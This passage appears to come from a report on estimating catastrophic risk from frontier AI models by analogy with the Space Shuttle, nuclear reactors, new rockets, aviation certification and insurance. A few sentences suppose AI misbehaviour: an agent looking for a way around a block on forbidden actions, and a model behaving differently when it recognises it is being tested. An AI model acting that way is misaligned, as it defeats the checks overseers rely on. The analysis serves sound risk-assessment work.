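Nobody has measured c. Rushby and colleagues propose asking regulators to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They present their account as a model of how aviation approval already works, and say it still needs testing.

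Daniels and Tudor report that the European aviation regulator does not accept good practice as the only protection against a software error that disables all the flight controls. It favours having independent teams write separate versions of the software, and American regulators disagree about how far to require this. The independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed together, but Hatton later analysed the data and found that a system taking a vote among three of them was five to nine times more reliable than a single program.

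Flight tests mainly check whether an aircraft behaves as its engineers predicted, rather than how often rare failures occur. Test pilots begin at moderate speeds and altitudes and move towards the aircraft's limits as measurements match the predictions. If they don't match, the engineers correct their model of the aircraft before the pilots go further.

When existing rules don't cover a new feature, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. In 2007, for example, it required the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries to be designed so that they could not heat up uncontrollably. The FAA could write that condition because it already knew how such batteries fail.

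### Spacecraft that fly only a few times

A new crewed spacecraft may carry people after one or two test flights. Engineers first test its parts in vacuum chambers, on vibrating tables and on engine stands, then test the assembled vehicle on the ground, and then fly it without a crew. On the first uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in December 2019, the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so it burned too much fuel to reach the International Space Station. While it was still in orbit, engineers found and fixed another software error that could have made two parts of the capsule collide before landing. Boeing flew the capsule again without a crew in 2022, and astronauts first flew in it in 2024.

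NASA combines tests with probabilistic risk assessment. For commercial flights to the space station, it limited the chance of losing the crew to 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days. Before astronauts first flew in SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020, NASA estimated the chance at 1 in 276. Showing with 95% confidence that the spacecraft met the limit, from flights alone, would take about 810 missions without a loss. Crew Dragon had made one uncrewed trip to the station. At the same confidence level, one success rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, so the estimate came almost entirely from the risk model and the ground tests behind it. The uncertainty in such a model is far wider than the gap between 1 in 276 and 1 in 270.

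A single test flight can still reveal an unexpected problem. The uncrewed Artemis I mission flew around the Moon in 2022, and its heat shield lost charred material in a way NASA had not predicted. Engineers reproduced the damage on the ground and traced it to gas trapped in the material. They understood the cause well enough to work out which path back through the atmosphere would avoid the problem, so NASA could keep the same type of heat shield for the crewed Artemis II and plan a different path.

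### Which of these methods suit a frontier model

These methods depend on known physics, parts with their own track records, and a design that doesn't change. A frontier model only partly meets these conditions.

Engineers can test a reactor design in a quarter-height model because the equations for steam and water hold at both sizes. AI researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text falls as they make the model larger, but they can't reliably predict which new skills it will gain. Tests of a small AI model are therefore weak evidence about rare failures in a larger one.

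Engineers can calculate a wing's safety margin because they measure its strength and its load in the same units. A developer can estimate a similar margin while a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model fails even the easy parts of an attack, it is some distance from completing one. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues leaves a margin of this kind. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on whether the model will use it, and nobody has a scale for how close it is to doing so.

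A language model consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and engineers can't look up how often one group of them has failed in other models. The software around an agent is more conventional, so engineers can test a program that blocks forbidden actions, and similar programs have long records. An event tree for an agent could therefore use good data on whether the block works but much weaker data on whether the agent attempts a forbidden action. The two are also linked because, unlike a stuck valve, an agent attempting a forbidden action may look for a way around the block.

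The tree also has to include the ways the system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound these failures. Frontier models can do many kinds of tasks in open-ended settings, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Special conditions have the same limitation, since a regulator can only write one for a danger it has recognised.

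**Software standards.** An aviation reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, but a frontier model's behaviour comes from training, so it has no such lines. This removes the main reason for giving c a high value, and attackers' repeated success in getting round safeguards is direct evidence for a low one.

A single version of an AI model varies less than an aircraft does, because every copy has the same weights and none wears out. Test results for one copy therefore apply to all copies in the same conditions. But Rushby and colleagues' argument builds confidence in six-month steps, and a model that its developer retires after a year has time for only two steps. The NRC took two and a half years to review the AP1000, including whether the AP600's tests covered it.

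A developer can imitate an uncrewed flight by running an agent against simulated targets, where it can't hurt anyone. The clock error on Starliner's uncrewed flight would have happened with astronauts on board too, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), so a clean simulated run is weaker evidence than a clean uncrewed flight.

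## How first-of-a-kind safety estimates compared with later experience

Crew Dragon has flown far too few missions to test NASA's estimate of a 1 in 276 chance of losing the crew. Some older systems have run long enough for people to compare predictions with outcomes.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

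Earlier flights provided data on part of the Shuttle's risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind used for the Shuttle's two boosters. That is about 1 in 25, though Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

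NASA officials also treated the safe return of earlier flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, and *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists seal problems on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. On one flight, the gas eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Because a test ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The engineers had designed the rings not to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they didn't understand the joint.

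NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk* (2004) gives the record at that point as two losses in 113 flights, and NASA flew 22 more without a loss. The table compares the two losses in 135 flights with the number of losses each estimate implies. Most of the estimates come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett.

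| Estimate | Basis | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | The Wiggins method with more historical data | About 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| NASA managers, 1986 | Judgement and past success | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| NASA engineers, 1986 | Working knowledge | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
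| NASA, 1995 | Risk model of some systems | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| NASA, 1998 | Similar model, parts not integrated | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA, 2003–2010 | Full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

The Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights are enough to reject the estimates based on judgement alone. Even at 1 in 1,000, the most pessimistic end of the 1982 range, the chance of two or more losses would be less than 1%. The record can't show which of the other estimates is most accurate, because it fits any loss rate between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 550. The estimates from 1995 onwards also apply to a Shuttle that NASA had already improved.

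Weatherwax's estimate was the best of the early ones and held up fairly well. It implied about four Shuttle losses, and chance can easily explain the difference from the actual two. He made it two years after the first flight, when the Shuttle had completed just a handful of successful missions, so he gave more weight to the records of other vehicles.

### Why the Shuttle's risk was highest at the start

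NASA later used its final Space Shuttle risk model, which included everything learned in 30 years, to calculate the risk at each stage of the program, adjusting the model to the design at the time. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports the result as a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight and a 1 in 90 chance by STS-133, one of the last flights. The risk was slightly worse than 1 in 12 soon after the first flight, once crews no longer had ejection seats.

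The early risk was high because the faults that destroyed Challenger and Columbia were there from the beginning. Foam could break off the fuel tank and hit the wing, and the booster seals could leak. NASA knew about both dangers before either accident but thought they were small. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have shown at the time, and that these two dangers account for most of the difference.

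Safe flights did not remove the Space Shuttle's faults. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after NASA learned from accidents what to fix. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the 1990s the risk rose by about 80%, because more debris hit the Shuttle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

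At a loss risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 12%, so the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were partly luck. Just before Challenger's last launch, a statistician using the method behind the 3/n bound could have told NASA that 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

The reconstruction is itself a risk model, built with hindsight. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights is about two, and there was one. That is reasonable agreement but weak evidence, and nobody can measure the true risk of a flight that happened once.

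### First launches of new rockets

Benjamin and colleagues compiled the history of 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times. The first five launches of each, 75 in total, had a 28% failure rate, compared with about 7% for all launches by the 19 systems. Thirteen of the fifteen had at least one failure in their first five flights. The Shuttle was one of the two exceptions, so five flights without a failure are not good evidence of low risk.

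They also tried to separate the dangers that engineers had understood from those that they had missed or underrated. For each vehicle, they compared the early loss rate from all causes with the early rate from understood causes:

- about 10 to 1 for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry;
- about 5 to 1 for the Shuttle;
- about 3 to 1 for the American Atlas;
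- about 1 to 1 for Delta, which engineers based on the earlier Thor rocket after replacing the parts that had proved unreliable.

Thor had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, so Delta's good start depended partly on failures that were counted against another rocket. Across the vehicles, the total loss rate halved about every 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault after it appeared.

Most of these ratios don't compare a prediction with an outcome, because nobody had made a risk model for most of the early rockets and the understood part of the risk is inferred from their later failure history. In an earlier version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues (2014) nevertheless base a guideline on the ratios. They suggest adding a margin of about four times the calculated risk for a new system built with new technology, under time pressure and with cost or schedule ranked as high as safety.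 A calculated risk of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100. The margin is up to nine times the calculated risk for work under extreme pressure, and zero for a design that has flown at least 125 times and stopped improving.

NASA engineers Cross and Vesely have since measured the same effect in a larger sample. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) covers the first and second flights of new American launch vehicles from 1980 to 2017. It includes only developers with at least five earlier successful launches and counts heavily modified models as new. Of the 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. This is lower than 28%, as expected for experienced developers whose "new" rockets were often upgrades.

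Cross and Vesely explain that a risk assessment usually describes a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have exposed most of the design errors, bad installations and quality problems that a new vehicle still has. For an imaginary rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid motors, they added up the early failure rates of each kind of part and estimated a 1 in 7 chance of failure on the first flight. The estimate falls to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure.

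They also propose a formula for combining the two kinds of estimate:

p = (1 − f) × (risk model's estimate) + f × (early-flight estimate).

Here f is 1 for a design that gets no credit for earlier experience or testing, and 0 for a fully mature one. If the risk model gives 1 in 100, the early-flight figure is 1 in 7.5, and f is one half, the combined risk is about 1 in 14. Someone has to choose f, and that choice affects the result more than the risk model does.

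### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1975 Norman Rasmussen's team calculated that a US commercial reactor would melt its core about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. According to the NRC's history of the study, the group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the executive summary's "soothing tones". The commission accepted the group's findings and, according to *Reports Summary Wash 1400*, warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk values in regulation or public policy.

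In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* notes that US commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt that early was about 2%. The paper still finds the accident consistent with WASH-1400, because it tested the study's probability for a very small release of radioactivity, like the one at Three Mile Island, and not its probability for a core melt.

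The longer record counts less strongly against the core-melt figure. Roughly a hundred US reactors have operated for most of the time since, adding more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. The study's figure implies about a 20% chance of at least one core melt over the whole period, so the US record alone isn't enough to reject it.

The world record is worse, with three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is three times the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000, though if the prediction were correct, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. Benjamin and colleagues, counting to 2012, put the actual rate at four times the prediction. They add that it could have been ten times the prediction at the time of the study, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. The tenfold figure is too harsh, since ending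 the count at an accident biases the rate upward. Chernobyl was also a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team hadn't studied.

Defenders of the study can point to another reading in the same paper. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as an accident from a known type of risk. At Three Mile Island the instruments didn't tell the operators what was happening inside the reactor, which the study hadn't considered. At Chernobyl the operators did dangerous things that risk models of the time left out. If one counts only Fukushima, the rate is about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. This is a fair defence of the calculations for the accidents that the team did include. It doesn't rescue the total, though, because people living near a reactor want to know how often it will melt for any reason. (The study's summary, which the NRC has published, includes a section on how anyone could know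 that the team had included all accidents.)

The study was much better at identifying the main sources of risk than at estimating the total. Before 1975 regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operator error contributed significantly to the risk, and Three Mile Island began as a small leak that the operators made worse. Wellock credits this match with restoring the study's reputation. The NRC had also said people should use the study for its ranking of risks rather than its total.

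### The Boeing 787's batteries

To get the 787 approved, Boeing estimated that a lithium-ion battery on the aircraft would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated, and regulators grounded the fleet. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that time would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

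The FAA had written a special condition about the Boeing 787's batteries overheating six years before one failed in Boston. Boeing had also tested the failure of a single cell, and it hadn't spread to the neighboring cells. Investigators concluded that in the Boston battery, a short circuit inside one cell set off the others. Boeing's redesign put more insulation between the cells and sealed the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft, so passengers' safety depends much less on how often a cell fails.

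### Estimates that proved too pessimistic

In 1986 the manufacturer's engineers put the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300 and managers at 1 in 100,000, while an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman based his own estimate on 250,000 seconds of running, during which the engines had about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each mission used an engine for 500 seconds, so he estimated a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine per mission.

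No main engine destroyed a Shuttle. One shut down during a launch in 1985 because of faulty temperature sensors, but the crew still reached orbit. If the consultant's estimate of 2 in 100 had been right, the engines would have had only about a 7% chance of getting through 135 flights without a loss, so he was probably too pessimistic, at least about the engines as NASA later improved them. At Marshall's 1 in 300, the chance would have been about 64%, so the record doesn't show whether that estimate was more accurate than the manufacturer's or the managers'.

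In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding estimated a rocket programme's failure rate by scoring it on the human mistakes that had caused past failures, such as poor testing. For the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, they predicted a failure rate of 4.46%, close to the actual rate of 6.67%. However, they ran the test after the programme had ended, and their scores for the individual causes were often well off.

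### Common sources of error

The worst estimates left out some of the ways a system could fail, many of which involved people. Williams and colleagues based their method on more than fifty failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and found that human error was the main root cause. Analysts tend to model what they have data on, such as the failure rates of valves and pumps. NASA's 1995 model of the Shuttle covered propulsion and only three of the orbiter's systems.

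Even when analysts list the right failures, they may treat them as independent. Each booster joint on Challenger had two O-rings, but the cold on launch morning stiffened both. The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out backup power for several reactors at once. The 787's battery cells appeared independent in Boeing's analysis and tests, but in service one overheated the next. Cross and Vesely warn that new rockets have many such dependencies because engineers can seldom afford to test the entire vehicle in flight conditions.

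Several of the other surprises happened because the tests differed from real use. Benjamin and colleagues report that NASA hadn't checked its model of foam damage to the wing over the full range of flight conditions. In 1999 a Titan IV left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a wrong exponent in the flight software. Testers missed the error because they had run the software with default values instead of the flight values.

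Some faults are almost impossible to find through either tests or flights. Orr describes an error in the Shuttle's software that could have left the crew without fuel for their steering jets. The error was present on 24 of the first 25 missions but had no effect, because it required one type of emergency to turn into another within a second and a half. Testers found it in March 1986, when the fleet wasn't flying.

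### What these cases can't show

First-of-a-kind safety estimates usually become well known after an accident, when investigators find and publish them. Engineers rarely reconstruct the risk of a system that never failed, so the well-known estimates include a disproportionate number of bad ones.

Estimates that are far too optimistic are also much easier to identify than estimates that are right or too cautious. If a manufacturer claims one failure in 10 million hours and the true rate is one in 50,000, the error may show up within months. By the 3/n bound, confirming a correct claim of one in 10 million takes 30 million hours without a failure. The share of known estimates that failed is therefore a poor guide to the share of all estimates that were wrong.

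Cross and Vesely's data avoids the first problem because they counted every qualifying new rocket, including the successful ones. But it compares early flights with later ones and contains no estimates made beforehand. It also covers only rockets, which work close to the limits of their materials and often fail visibly. Benjamin and colleagues say most of their data comes from the space programme too, so their factor of four or five is a weak guide to how wrong an estimate for a reactor might be, and a weaker one for an AI model.

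A frontier developer couldn't apply the factor to the worst harms, because it multiplies a calculated risk from known causes, and no developer has a good enough calculation of that risk. The launch records suggest that an assessor could instead start from how often similar new systems have failed, as Weatherwax did.

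## Choosing a reference class for a frontier model

An assessor who wants to start from the record of similar systems has to decide which systems are similar. A frontier model is software, a new technology and a possible tool for criminals, and these categories have very different histories.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek says it arises whenever we can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on the classification. The traveller who wondered whether her flight to Oslo would be late had this problem.

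Many philosophers regard the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, which defines a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases. Hájek argues that most rival theories share the problem, including versions of the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A version that allows any consistent beliefs avoids the problem but gives people no guidance. If the theory also requires beliefs to fit the evidence, people have to decide which past cases are evidence about the present one, and the problem returns. He concludes that every probability is relative to a class, so "the probability that this model causes a catastrophe" is incomplete until someone names the class. An assessor still has to choose which class's probability to act on.

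The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice is sensible but gives no way to choose between two classes that are narrow in different ways. For example, an assessor might have good statistics on agents that write software and on agents that work in hospitals, but none on agents that write software for hospitals.

Statistical methods help in choosing a reference class when there are many outcomes to compare. A University of Kent blog post discusses a 2009 proposal by Cheng, a legal scholar, to choose between classes with Akaike's information criterion, a formula that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. A court could then at least choose consistently. But if no past AI model has caused a catastrophe, dividing the models into smaller classes can't improve the fit, so the formula will favour the widest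 class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for any individual case, and an assessor of a new frontier model usually has only one case.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference classes are well regarded in project planning. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about planning a new school curriculum. Kahneman's team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

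Kahneman and Amos Tversky called an estimate based on the details of a plan an inside view, and one based on the results of similar ventures an outside view. Reference class forecasting is a method for taking the outside view. A planner collects similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in it. She doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, because the past results already include the effects of unforeseen delays and accidents.

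For reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg requires a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful, narrow enough to be comparable, and backed by credible data. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends at least 20 to 30 past projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that the method also assumes the new project will do no better or worse than the old ones. Any adjustment for the new project's special features therefore needs a separate reason.

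A frontier developer could easily find 30 earlier models, but all of them have the same result for catastrophic harm, so there is no distribution in which to place the new one. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) finds the outside view more accurate for most projects but acknowledges that this method may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. People who assess frontier models are mainly concerned with such outcomes, which are rare in road building.

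### Rocket launches, where the law names a class

US law partly settles the choice of class for new rockets. A company that wants a launch licence must estimate the probability that its rocket will fail, which the FAA uses to judge the danger to the public from debris and other hazards. If the vehicle has flown fewer than two times, section 450.131 of the federal launch rules requires the estimate to account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once the vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must account for its own flights in a statistically valid way. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all US commercial launch and reentry licensing now falls under these rules.

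The law leaves open what counts as similar circumstances. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) lists five factors, including the vehicle's design, the team's experience and the country, but says that dividing such a small record by all five may be impractical. Failure rates differed greatly with experience. Between 1980 and 2002, developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts with new vehicles, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

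The guide starts from the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the class rather than from these rates. That upper end is about 86% for a newcomer and 40% for an experienced developer. The FAA can then adjust the figure for the particular company. If the figure is too high, the launch looks more dangerous than it is, which protects people near the flight path.

In August 2025 the FAA invited comments on a draft of newer guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the draft, an applicant chooses criteria for similarity, which can cover the vehicle, the developer's approach to reliability and the maturity of its safety organisation. The applicant may give each past flight a weight between 0 and 1, and should check that each criterion makes a real difference to the failure rate.

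The draft's example uses the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, of which 19 in 67 failed. Analysts sorted the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand new. The failure rates were 71% (10 of 14), 15% (4 of 27) and 19% (5 of 26). The first group is clearly distinct, but the other two overlap too much to treat as separate classes.

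Under the draft, a new stage, type of propulsion or developer can reduce the weight of past flights or remove them from the estimate, but a refined guidance algorithm should not. The company also checks its estimate against later failures. If it predicted an 8% chance of failure and the two latest failures came eight or fewer flights apart, it should reconsider its method, including its choice of similar vehicles.

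An AI regulator could copy much of this procedure, but it would have to decide whether further training is more like a refined algorithm or a new stage. It could test that decision against common failures, such as faulty code, but for catastrophic failures it would have no results to use in checking its criteria or correcting its estimate.

### Candidate classes for frontier models

**Earlier models** are the most obvious candidate, and developers already use them as a baseline. The class has many members, and they resemble the new model in design, training and use. Their records contain no catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about a model with new skills, just as a single predecessor's record is.

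Other proposals come from law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for frontier AI from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. The paper designs rules for legal responsibility and does not estimate failure rates, so an assessor who borrows its comparisons has to check separately whether failure rates in those fields apply to frontier AI.

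They choose aviation software because developers must document it thoroughly and outside reviewers check it. Authorities investigate airliner crashes and know how many hours airliners fly, so the data are unusually good. But an assessor who used this class would give a frontier model credit for precautions, such as tracing requirements to code, that its developer couldn't have taken. Kierans and colleagues cite Rismani and colleagues' finding that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal dangers in machine-learning systems, provided that developers keep monitoring the systems after release.

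Cyberattacks are a better match for deliberate misuse. There are many past attacks, and Kierans and colleagues use cybersecurity as their example of harm from adversaries. But the available counts are incomplete, and they come from a period when attackers had to have skill or hire someone who did. If a model supplies the skill, attacks could be far more frequent than in the past. The class also has little bearing on an agent that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

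Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel, because a reactor meltdown and an AI system escaping human control could both cause more harm than any company could pay for. But nuclear power has a long operating record, and they acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. Technologies with equally bad worst cases can reach them at very different rates, and a language model has no equivalent of the physics that limits how a reactor can fail.

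**New dangerous technologies** form the loosest class. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) studies six kinds of catastrophic risk, such as cyber offence and sudden loss of control. For each, it maps a causal path to the harm and compares the risk with one analogous historical event. This helps show how a disaster might unfold, but it can't provide a frequency. A frequency would also require a count of the new technologies that did no harm, and an analyst who looks for events that resemble a disaster will pass over those.

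### Laplace's rule of succession

Because the earlier-models class contains no catastrophe, its observed rate of zero is no use as an estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better one in the eighteenth century, and Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's run of safe products is a form of it. Suppose an event has an unknown probability p, the same on every trial, and an assessor considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After n trials without the event, she weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would produce such a record. The average of p is then

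∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

If the event has happened r times in n trials, the average is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The assessor in effect adds two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without. The FAA's 2005 guide accepts this calculation for a rocket that has flown at least twice. After eight flights without a failure, the formula gives a failure probability of 1 in 10, close to the 9% in the guide's table.

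Suppose, for illustration, that developers have released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, that the next one causes a catastrophe. Most of that figure comes from the imaginary trials the rule adds. The FAA's draft guidance uses a different starting belief, the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a failure and half a success and would give 1 in 102. Neither starting belief is clearly better, and 50 releases without a catastrophe aren't enough to choose between them. The choice matters much less when a class contains failures. For the group of rockets that failed in 10 of 14 flights, the two methods give 69% and 70%.

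The number of relevant trials is also uncertain. If only the last five of the 50 models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the record has five relevant trials and the rule gives 1 in 7. If the new model is the first with a dangerous skill, there are no relevant trials and the rule gives 1 in 2. Hardly anyone would defend 1 in 2 as a forecast, since it is only the average of all possible probabilities.

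Rising capability causes a more serious error, because the rule assumes that p stays constant. Suppose the true risk is 1 in a million for the first model and doubles with each release. The chance of getting through 19 releases without a catastrophe is then about 56%. Laplace's rule, whose estimate falls with each clean release, would put the risk of the twentieth at 1 in 21, or about 5%, while the true risk would be 52%.

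New rockets tend to improve with each flight, so an assessor who assumes a constant failure rate usually overestimates the risk. AI developers also fix faults, but each new release can do more, and nobody knows whether the fixes or the added capabilities have the larger effect on the risk of the worst harms.

From 5,000 years of recorded history, Laplace calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood why it rises. A developer that understood similarly well why its model behaves safely wouldn't need to count releases.

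### One estimate from three classes

The table shows how the estimated chance that a new frontier model causes a catastrophe in its first year of use varies with the choice of reference class. The figures are illustrative because each row depends on an untested assumption.

| Reference class | Record | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets by experienced developers | 15 failures in 151 early flights | A release is like an early flight | 1 in 10 |
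| Earlier frontier models | No catastrophe in 50 releases | Laplace's rule applies | 1 in 52 |
| Nuclear reactors | 3 major accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | A year of use is like a reactor-year | 1 in 6,700 |

The highest estimate is 670 times the lowest. If developers released 50 such models a year, the rocket class would imply five catastrophes a year, the earlier models about one a year, and the reactors about one every 130 years.

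The clean record is evidence against the rocket class. If each release had a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the chance of 50 releases without one would be about 0.5%, so past models were almost certainly safer than new rockets. The record doesn't rule out a risk that high for a future model with new abilities. The other two estimates both fit the record, although they differ by a factor of about 130.

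The choice of unit can change an estimate as much as the choice of class. If an assessor compares a release with a reactor's 40-year working life instead of one year of operation, the nuclear estimate rises to about 1 in 170. A model that serves millions of people at once has no natural equivalent of a reactor-year.

### Insurers without a loss history

Insurers also have to choose reference classes, because they set prices from past losses. In 2025 and 2026 several of them declined to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted an exclusion for some liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

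Other insurers sold narrow cover. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy comes from Armilla, a company that tests AI tools, and uses the tool's own test results in place of a loss history. This can work for a chatbot that starts giving customers wrong answers, because such errors are common enough to measure before and after the decline, but it offers no way to price a catastrophe.

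An insurer can misjudge each customer's risk and still make money if its errors cancel out over thousands of policies. That depends on the losses being mostly independent. If thousands of customers use the same frontier model, one fault could produce claims from many of them at once.

The nuclear industry had a similar difficulty at its start. Kierans and colleagues describe the US solution, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a reactor accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap lets victims receive compensation quickly without anyone estimating the full loss, but, as they point out, it does not limit the harm itself. They also cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern themselves, which insurers can examine without a history of meltdowns.

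*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes that have never happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, including what causes each disaster and what might stop it. A separate group, working like an insurer's underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. The paper's mathematical model supports keeping the groups independent and studying several kinds of risk in parallel. Past cases in any reference class can't include harms that nobody has yet imagined, and the method addresses this gap. The probabilities are still judgements, however, and the paper acknowledges that some ambiguity will remain.

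### Whether a poor class is better than none

People who favour using an imperfect reference class can point out that a developer has to release a model or hold it back without waiting for a better class. An assessor without an outside view will rely on an inside view, usually supplied by people who know the plan well and want it to go ahead. NASA's managers took the inside view of the Shuttle, and the record of older rockets would have given them a much better estimate of its risk. The FAA assigns a failure probability to rockets that have never flown, and it accounts for its uncertainty by choosing a high one.

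Critics reply that the FAA's classes contain failures and that later flights show whether the estimate was reasonable. A class for AI catastrophe has neither advantage. With a 670-fold range to choose from, a developer could pick the class that suits it and present the result as a statistic. Readers of a figure such as 1 in 6,700 may also forget that it rests on treating a language model as a power station. The worst harms may not resemble anything in the class, and developers are poorly prepared for this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

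None of the classes above could justify a developer's claim that its model is safe enough, so the critics are right on that point. But a class can still show that a claim needs more support. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million per year, it is claiming that its model is about 150 times safer than a nuclear reactor, and it should be able to explain why.

An assessor could make manipulation harder by choosing several reference classes before seeing any test results and publishing the estimate from each. Following the FAA's cautious approach, she could then start from the highest estimate that is still plausible given the record. In the example that would be 1 in 52, and the developer could lower it only with evidence about the model itself.

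## Tests before release and the conditions of real use

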